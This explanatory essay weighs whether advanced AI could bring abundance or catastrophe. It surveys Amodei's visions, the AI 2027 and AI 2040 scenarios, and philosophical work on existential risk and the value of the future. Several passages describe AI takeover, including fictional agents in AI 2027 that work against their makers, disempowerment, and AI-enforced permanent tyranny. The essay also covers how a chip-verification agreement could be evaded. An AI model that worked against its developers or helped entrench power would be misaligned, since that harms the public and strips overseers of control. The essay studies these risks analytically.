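# Could advanced AI make the future dramatically better, and what is at stake if it does not?

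## The question, the possible outcomes and the terms

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, such as research, programming, medicine and management. Several companies are trying to build it. Some people who have thought hard about the consequences expect it to end most disease and poverty within decades. Others expect it to kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, and many think that either a very good or a very bad outcome is possible. Governments have to set policy before anyone knows who is right, and their decisions may depend partly on how people describe the stakes to them.

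Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. Most diseases would have cures, people would live longer, and poor countries would grow faster. Amodei called this guesswork about a world in which everything goes right, and he thinks most people underestimate both the risks and the benefits.

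Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the reverse. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They argue that if any group builds it with methods and understanding like today's, every person on Earth will die, because the system would develop goals that conflict with human ones and would easily win the conflict. They still see hope, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

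These two positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because Amodei describes what happens if AI's builders succeed, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result of continuing as they are. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, roughly accepts both. It describes AI taking over the work that drives innovation and enormously speeding up change, which may lead to great prosperity, extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

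The two sides also have different systems in mind. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, which is much more than advanced AI requires. The "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) of 80,000 Hours can match people in nearly all mental work, or at least in the kinds that matter most to the economy, which is close to advanced AI. As of December 2026, AI agents can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It is weaker at open-ended work, where answers can't be checked quickly. The best systems therefore surpass experts in some fields but don't yet match skilled people across most cognitive work.

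### Four claims inside "attainable"

To call the good future attainable is to make four claims at once, and each can be false while others are true:

1. The technology can produce abundance, a state in which goods, health care and knowledge are cheap enough that nearly everyone can have far more of them than today.
2. Humanity can build the technology without an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.
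3. The gains reach most people.
4. The result is good by a sound moral standard.

People who doubt that AI will bring abundance mostly point to bottlenecks. Amodei himself says that extra intelligence does little to speed up cell growth, human trials that take years, or answers to scientific questions that lack the necessary data. He expects AI to eventually work around many of these limits. Someone who thinks they are harder to overcome could expect only modest gains, even if AI is safe and fairly shared.

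Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim about safety, and their argument doesn't require them to dispute the one about abundance. A machine able to defeat all of humanity could presumably cure cancer too, but they doubt that anyone could get it to do so. An optimist who talks about cures and a pessimist who talks about control may therefore argue for a long time before they identify what they disagree about.

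Distribution is a separate problem, because a few people could own AI even if it is safe and productive. 80,000 Hours points out that a small group with a vast AI workforce would depend much less on other people to get things done, and would have little incentive to look after them. Amodei thinks sharing the benefits fairly between countries will take deliberate effort.

The moral claim is the least familiar. People might be healthy, rich and free in a world that still falls far short of what was possible, perhaps because they mistreat beings whose interests they overlook. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, use the word "eutopia" for a near-best future, one that achieves most of the value that was possible. A future can be dramatically better than the present without being near-best.

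It helps to consider the claims separately because someone can be fairly confident in each one and still think the good future less likely than not. Suppose a person gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

### What could take its place

The simplest alternative to describe is extinction, in which a superintelligence comes into conflict with humanity and kills everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that humanity will die out eventually because the universe will not support life forever, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. She also argues that intelligent, sentient successors could replace *Homo sapiens* without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though many people would disagree.

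Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. This could happen without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe AI gradually replacing human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state. People then lose influence through voting and consumer choice and also, less visibly, because institutions depend less on their participation. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content, but that reason weakens if machines supply both.

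In a permanent tyranny, a few humans stay in charge. In Greaves's example, advanced technology lets a totalitarian regime take permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live badly. Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators die and their followers waver. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, explains how AI might remove those weaknesses: a digital enforcer can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals have not drifted. This would be lock-in, in which institutions, values or rulers become so entrenched that later generations can hardly change them.

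Lock-in can also spoil a world that looks like a success. A society might provide abundance for every human while its economy runs on billions of digital minds that can suffer and have no legal protection. Nobody knows whether such minds will exist. If they do, and early laws that leave them unprotected become permanent, the society would be morally poor despite its wealth, and its human citizens might never notice.

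The remaining alternatives are less final. A terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people, and the survivors could then rebuild. This would be one of the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe. It would become one only if the survivors were reduced to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returned, as in another of Greaves's cases.

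Stagnation is the outcome in which nobody builds advanced AI, whether because of a ban, a technical dead end or a loss of interest. Life goes on much as it does now, which is less safe than it may seem. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, some of which better medicine might have prevented.

### Which outcomes people could undo

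*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) treats every existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in and distinguishes between a world without humans, a world without civilisation and a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Extinction, disempowerment and permanent tyranny are irreversible by definition. A morally poor world is irreversible only if its values or laws become locked in; otherwise reformers can still try to change them, as opponents of slavery did. People can recover from the pandemic in the example above, and a society that goes without advanced AI can decide to build it later.

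This difference matters more to a decision-maker than the size of the immediate damage. Governments learn largely by trial and error. A regulator who wrongly keeps a good drug off the market can license it the following year and learn from the mistake, though people may have died in the meantime. Trial and error works only if someone is left afterwards with the power to change course. When an error would remove that power, the decision-maker has to choose correctly the first time, and has to rely on indirect evidence because there is no earlier case to learn from.

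The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart at the time. Greaves points out that people living just after a worldwide AI-backed takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, since even a regime that looked unshakeable might fall. Officials can only estimate how likely an event is to be permanent and how much would be lost if it were. A temporary state of affairs can also become permanent in stages. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years, spends them finding ways to hold on for twenty more, and within that time obtains the AI that makes the regime permanent.

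Stagnation is the most reversible of these outcomes for humanity as a whole, since a later generation can still build what this one declined to build, but it is final for anyone who dies in the meantime. Whether a long delay is a precaution with little downside or a grave loss therefore depends on whose interests count.

### Whose interests count

On a person-affecting view, we should consider only the interests of people who exist or who will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, we should also consider lives that may or may not come to exist, including those of distant generations.

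Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* compares saving a life now with reducing the risk of human extinction. A donor has $4,500. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation will save one child, who will go on to live another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative will raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If humanity survives, the donor expects it to produce a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) further good lives of about 70 years each. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10 lives, or 700 years, compared with 70 years from saving the child.

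An impersonal view that adds up good years favours the nuclear charity by ten to one. A person-affecting view favours the child, because nearly all of the 700 years belong to people who may never exist. Among the eight billion or so people alive today, the same donation saves less than a millionth of a life in expectation.

Both views come in many versions, and each has implications that its supporters would rather avoid. The person-affecting view is appealing because morality seems to ask us to make people happy while being, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, "neutral about making happy people". But some versions imply that parents who could have either a healthy child or a different child with a life barely worth living do nothing wrong in choosing the second, since neither child exists beforehand to have a claim. The best-known impersonal view ranks outcomes by total well-being.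 It implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any smaller population of people who flourish, a result that philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves writes in *Population axiology* that philosophers have proved that no theory of this kind can satisfy all of several conditions that almost everybody finds compelling. Any choice of view therefore means giving up at least one of these intuitions.

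For AI, the two views agree on more than the donor's case suggests. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes wide agreement that the interests of existing people already give some reason to reduce the risk of it. The views disagree about how much to give up to reduce that risk further. If advanced AI would save lives, some existing people would die during each year of delay who could have been saved, while most of those who would gain from a safer transition have not been born and may never be. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considers timing only from the person-affecting view, and he wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse that view all things considered.

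### The evidence and its weak points

Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of advanced AI, so all the evidence about its long-run effects is indirect. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. It may be impossible to settle any of these by argument alone, and other kinds of evidence have different gaps.

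| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Detailed accounts of how a good or bad future might unfold | Detail makes a story more convincing, though each added detail makes it less likely to come true |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons for ranking one future above another, or for taking a danger seriously | The conclusion rests on premises that nobody can test |
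| Economic models | Growth and wages under stated assumptions | Results swing with the assumptions, above all about which tasks resist automation |
| Measured benefits | Trials and field data on AI already in use | Today's gains may be a poor guide to those from much stronger systems |
| Tests and incidents | Observed misbehaviour by AI systems, in experiments and in the world | Test conditions can be artificial, and small failures may not resemble large ones |
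| Forecasts | Estimates of the catastrophe probability, or "p(doom)": the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe | Forecasters have no track record on events without precedent |
| Cost-benefit models | Comparisons of risk, delay and spending, often using the value of a statistical life: the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay for small cuts in risk | Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the advice, and a price for small risks may not carry over to the death of everyone |
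| Survey experiments | The effect of framing, meaning which aspects of a subject a message stresses, such as benefits, present harms or extinction | An answer on a questionnaire may fade within weeks and is not a vote |
| Public decisions | Laws, treaties and the reasons officials gave for them | The stated reason may differ from the one that moved the official |

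## What the detailed visions and scenarios describe

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) argues for a timetable in which the good outcome arrives five to ten years after somebody builds what Amodei calls powerful AI. Such a system is smarter than Nobel laureates and can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work on its own for weeks, and although it has no body, it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei thought this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026. No system yet meets the whole definition, so the five to ten years have not begun.

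He rejects two extreme views of what would happen next. One is that such a system would transform the world within days, which ignores how long it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that it would add very little because data and social habits limit progress. To find a position in between, he uses the economic idea of marginal returns. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots. For any task, we can ask how much extra intelligence would help and what would limit progress once there was plenty of it.

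Amodei names five limits. Physical processes take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that a huge increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead. People also impose limits through laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both work. Finally, there are physical laws, such as those that restrict how many transistors fit on a chip. Only the physical laws are absolute. AI might get round some of the other limits, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

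### How a century of medicine becomes a decade

The estimate for biology rests on Amodei's view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines are examples. He believes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing in general. And because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

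At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both imply the same average speed, but a single year is too short for experiments that have to happen in sequence.

Clinical trials could slow AI-driven medical progress, but in "Machines of Loving Grace" Dario Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The mRNA vaccines for Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Allowing about a year per drug, he projects treatments for nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

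The tenfold figure is a guess, and it depends heavily on how fast the rest of biology advances. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at today's pace, making the first half ten times faster speeds up the whole by only 5.5 times, and a century's progress takes about 18 years. Amodei gets the full tenfold by assuming that everything else mostly follows from the big discoveries. His claim about lifespan has less support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century, and he extends that trend, but he concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem.

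Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the online discussion of his essay, one critic doubted that anyone could be confident that AI far beyond human researchers would find no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

### Where the optimism thins out

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from laboratory science to society. He applies his argument about biology to the brain and guesses that medicine could cure most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, on the same timetable. But he says he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease, and he thinks conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder to treat.

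He is hopeful about health in poor countries but less sure about income. Perhaps half of the medical gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, since campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would take about ten years to approach China's figure of roughly $13,000, even if the population didn't grow.

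He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals, and then share the benefits with countries that support it. This political strategy could fail or provoke the conflict it is meant to win, and he says himself that success is perhaps not even likely.

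He worries less about how people will find meaning than about how they will earn an income. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, yet they still enjoy games, friendships and difficult projects. But once AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, he expects the present economic system to stop making sense, and he has only sketches of what might replace it. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Of the four claims inside "attainable", he argues for abundance, expresses a hope about distribution and assumes safety.

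### What has to be survived first

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would worry that the newcomers might have hostile goals, or that, if they simply obeyed orders, a terrorist could hire some of them to make a weapon or a dictator could use them to seize power. The adviser would also worry that even peaceful newcomers could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and that the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresaw.

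Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively, and he doesn't think disaster is inevitable or even probable. He is gloomier about jobs than in the first essay. He repeats a 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, while the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year.

Reducing one danger can increase another. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies that take that time may lose their lead over authoritarian states. Surveillance that could stop a bioterrorist could also support a tyranny. Amodei would deny advanced chips to autocracies, which might give democracies a few years to work on safety. He would begin regulation with rules that make companies disclose what they find. He writes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would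 carry on and nobody has a way to enforce a deal.

The head of an AI company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. This doesn't make him wrong, and he also lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power. But his case against slowing down depends on a factual claim about enforcement that other writers dispute.

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, would reject a slowdown even if governments could enforce one. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His hopes for medicine resemble Amodei's, but he treats talk of existential risk as part of a long campaign to demoralise people about technology, so in his account delay causes deaths and has no benefit. If delay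 does make catastrophe less likely, it could also save lives, so the number of patients who die waiting can't settle the question alone.

### Two bad endings and a plan to avoid them

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes year-by-year scenarios with figures. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues, follows a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The company's second generation of AI agents is mostly aligned with its wishes. The third is misaligned but not hostile, and the fourth works against its makers.

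When staff find evidence of this, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company replaces the system with one it can control, and a small group of people ends up in charge of superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the second ending as an irreversible concentration of power. Neither ending is the good future, though the second might seem good to people who share in its wealth.

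In July 2026 the group published a story about what it would like to happen. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
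2. They track down existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which rises for both countries at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Heavily guarded data centres confine these systems while billions of copies work on how to make stronger AI safe.
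5. Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that they have succeeded, AI takes over a few ultimate safeguards, such as control of nuclear weapons. People continue to decide policy, and superintelligence follows.

Even this slower growth is extremely fast by present standards. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced the 80,000 Hours interview, describe annual growth of about 85% by 2032–33, capped at one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans having jobs by 2036–37. The AI Futures Project describes world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. For comparison, the "extreme change" case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a study published by Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030.

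A "citizen's dividend" replaces most wages. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for collapsing prices. Paying every American $1.6 million would take more than $500 trillion a year, over fifteen times what the American economy produces now. The countries also have to limit growth to keep the peace. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years.

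Alexander uses these figures to answer accelerationists. Someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035 under Plan A, while the alternative Alexander fears is an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033. He adds that if AI is going to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. But the choice seems to matter even then, because governments that had agreed to audit every large data centre might delay useful products for years and get little safety in return.

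### Could better algorithms break the deal?

Plan A works by counting chips, but the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after about six years a group with 1.5% of the world's chips, the share that inspectors might miss, could do what takes all of the chips today. Eventually a machine of the size a university might own would be enough, and inspectors could not find all of those.

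According to Alexander, the planners accept this. They would take some modest measures to slow research into algorithms, but they think stopping it entirely could require authoritarian methods or a general slowdown of the economy. They would therefore treat the agreement as temporary and finish the safety work within a decade or two, before cheating becomes easy. They calculate that a secret project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth attempting.

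That reply holds only if safety research finishes before the deal stops working, and nobody knows how long the research will take. Part of the plan may also shorten the time available. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that Plan A makes advances in algorithms public. This stops either country from building a secret lead, but presumably it also gives every improvement to anyone with hidden chips. One reader of the project's blog pointed out that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed America.

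The politics may be harder than the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can't settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to accept. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. The planners think China would agree because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, which explains why China would sign better than it explains why the United States would.

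Rodriguez and Cox give a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. Together these imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows this route and avoids catastrophe. Other routes could also end well, so the overall chance of a good future may be higher.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario's author has to say what happens next, which exposes assumptions that a general statement would hide. "The great powers should cooperate on AI" gives critics little specific to dispute. Plan A specifies who inspects which buildings and what happens to the chips inspectors miss, so Friedman and others can identify the step they doubt. A coherent scenario also counters the claim that no route exists, because anyone who says a verified agreement is impossible now has to explain which part of the inspection scheme would fail.

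Some parts of a scenario are easier to make coherent than others, because the author decides what the characters do. According to Alexander, the planners let America make only good choices but tried to make every other country behave realistically. The scenario therefore tests whether China might accept an offer, but not whether an American president would make one. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, calls the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand than the one described.

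Even a coherent story may be very unlikely. If a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all twenty happen is about 12%. Yet added details tend to make a story seem more likely to readers, because they make it easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

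By the same logic, disproving a detail in *AI 2027* does not make human extinction much less likely if many other sequences lead to it. An ending is at least as likely as any one story that reaches it. Amodei relies on this when he rejects the standard story of AI seeking power but still takes the danger seriously. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. His own argument that ten times the discoveries would lead to a compressed century deserves the same suspicion.

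Several contrasting scenarios are less likely to mislead than a single vivid one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five in *The future of AI*, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosive acceleration, so that officials could test a policy against each. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise includes a "take-off" case, with strong growth and dangerously misaligned systems, among its scenarios. Officials can look for policies that do tolerably well in every scenario without knowing which is most likely.

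### Which dated predictions have come true

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so people can check its predictions. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, the predicted score was 85% and the actual score was 74.5%. The overall estimate depends on the method of averaging, with 58 to 66% by category and a mean of 75% across individual predictions.

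By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by about four months, close to the predicted six. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. It described the Chinese state merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power, and neither seems to have happened. Public attention to AI, as measured by one survey, had not risen as predicted, and security at the leading companies was weaker than in the story.

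The two grades aren't quite comparable, because the authors dropped some older predictions before the second. They also graded their own predictions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provides some outside support. Its staff had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a more mixed record. A two-year scorecard published in 2026 rated three of its predictions as on track and one as wrong, and left four undecided.

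Events can happen later than a scenario describes even if it is roughly right about the pace. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to its authors' single most likely date for AI at the level of top human experts, but their median dates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland later moved this explanation from a footnote to the foreword. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

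The only predictions that anyone has been able to grade come from the early chapters and concern test scores, revenue, coding and the behaviour of companies and governments. They are good evidence that the authors understand how quickly AI is improving. They provide much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, because that depends on different assumptions, and fast progress in coding is just as compatible with the decade of cures that Amodei describes.

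## Philosophical arguments about how good the future could be

Most scenarios of advanced AI end within a decade or two of its arrival. Philosophers who study the long-run future look much further ahead, because the total that humanity could gain or lose affects how much risk and delay it should accept now. Although experiments can't test their conclusions, readers can check the arithmetic and identify the assumptions behind each step.

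### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by arguing for speed, because stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to sustain happy lives. He estimates how many potential lives are lost to delay in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have sketched but not built, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second. Simulating a human brain may take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For anyone who doubts that a simulated person could be conscious, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star,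 and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to imply that it should develop technology as fast as it can. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose humanity has a billion years to use these resources. A ten-year delay would waste one hundred-millionth of the total, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1% of a billion years in expectation, which is ten million years. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only slightly more than one in a hundred million.

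This reasoning requires an impersonal view on which people's welfare adds up and counts equally whenever they live. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting of the future, but it would fail with a constant discount of 1% a year, because an endless future would then be worth only about a hundred times as much as the present year.

On a person-affecting view, the sum is much smaller. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive, a loss Bostrom puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Some people alive today might otherwise live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, and they would lose far more. But they would also miss those benefits if they died of old age during a delay, so someone with this view has to balance speed against safety. Bostrom's 2026 timing model addresses this tradeoff.

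### How long would humanity last?

The ten-million-year figure depends on the assumption that humanity will survive for a very long time if it avoids catastrophe this century. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five, because the same risk returns in the next century. If every century has the same value, the gain is one century's worth of value, at this or any other constant level of risk. If each century were instead better than the last by the same amount, the gain at 20% risk would be five times the value of the first century, which is still far from astronomical.

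The gain is astronomical only if existential risk falls to a very low level and stays there. For humanity to expect another billion years, the risk must be about one in ten million per century. Many people who work on existential risk believe that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will be safe afterwards. Thorstad thinks they have given too little reason to believe this. He also objects to calculations that assume people will fill all the available space, because birth rates tend to fall as countries grow richer.

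Advanced AI might provide the missing reason, because a system stable enough to preserve a regime forever might also be able to keep the peace that long. If so, the argument that the stakes are enormous would depend on the same technology that creates the danger.

### The all-or-nothing assumption

Bostrom expresses the same priority in a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes, which is reasonable if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, with little in between. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful under those conditions. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption that futures divide this way Dichotomy, and includes in it the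 further condition that nothing we do can move the future to a point between the two extremes.

If the assumption is false, Maxipok can give bad advice. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. Someone who follows Maxipok would set up the government, even though humanity can expect 99% of the value of a safe and free future without it and 95% with it.

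Officials facing such a choice could roughly estimate the risk of a terrorist attack, but nobody knows how to measure a 5% fall in the value of civilisation. They might well choose the world government because they could quantify only its benefit.

### How one flaw could cost most of the value

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much attention as survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. But this compares complete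 solutions to the two problems, neither of which exists. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that people may be unable to make progress on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

The calculation depends on the 10% figure, which seems too low for a world of abundance. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like on a peaceful Earth with its nature restored. At first, such a world seems to lack nothing.

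But abundance gives people more of what they want, and they may want the wrong things or overlook those who suffer for it. Slavery and the subjugation of women came from people's beliefs more than from scarcity. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. If those animals' suffering matters, the world has become worse in this respect as it has become richer.

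Digital minds could raise a similar problem on a larger scale. If people own them as they own software, the minds may be much worse off than they need to be, but if the minds can vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and take control of society. Philosophers also disagree about whether a life goes well because of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. Doctors and charities can ignore this disagreement today because better health helps on any of these accounts, but it would matter to a civilisation able to design new minds. Such a civilisation might fill the world with blissful beings that have no friends and know nothing, which could be very good or very bad depending on which account is right.

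A Forethought essay suggests that the value of the future may be closer to a product of several factors than to a sum, in which success in one respect could make up for failure in another. If ten independent factors matter, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, a future that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each achieves only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. The essay's own example uses five factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The average future then achieves about 3% of the maximum, and a future better than three-quarters of the others achieves only 3.4%.

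Much of this result comes from treating the factors as independent. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be one-sixth, or about 17%, more than five times as high. Multiplying the factors is also an assumption, which Forethought supports by comparing the future to a human life. Someone with severe chronic pain who is otherwise fortunate may still live well, but their wellbeing might be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone with an exceptionally good life. It is less obvious that a happy and free society would lose most of its value if it had little cultural variety.

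The product model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If no factor can fall below zero, the product can't either, so a world full of torture scores about the same as an empty one. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix this, because two of them multiply to a positive. MacAskill mostly sets aside futures that are worse than nothing. He would give suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness, but he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. Someone who gives suffering more weight, or thinks it more likely, would prioritize preventing the worst futures over perfecting good ones.

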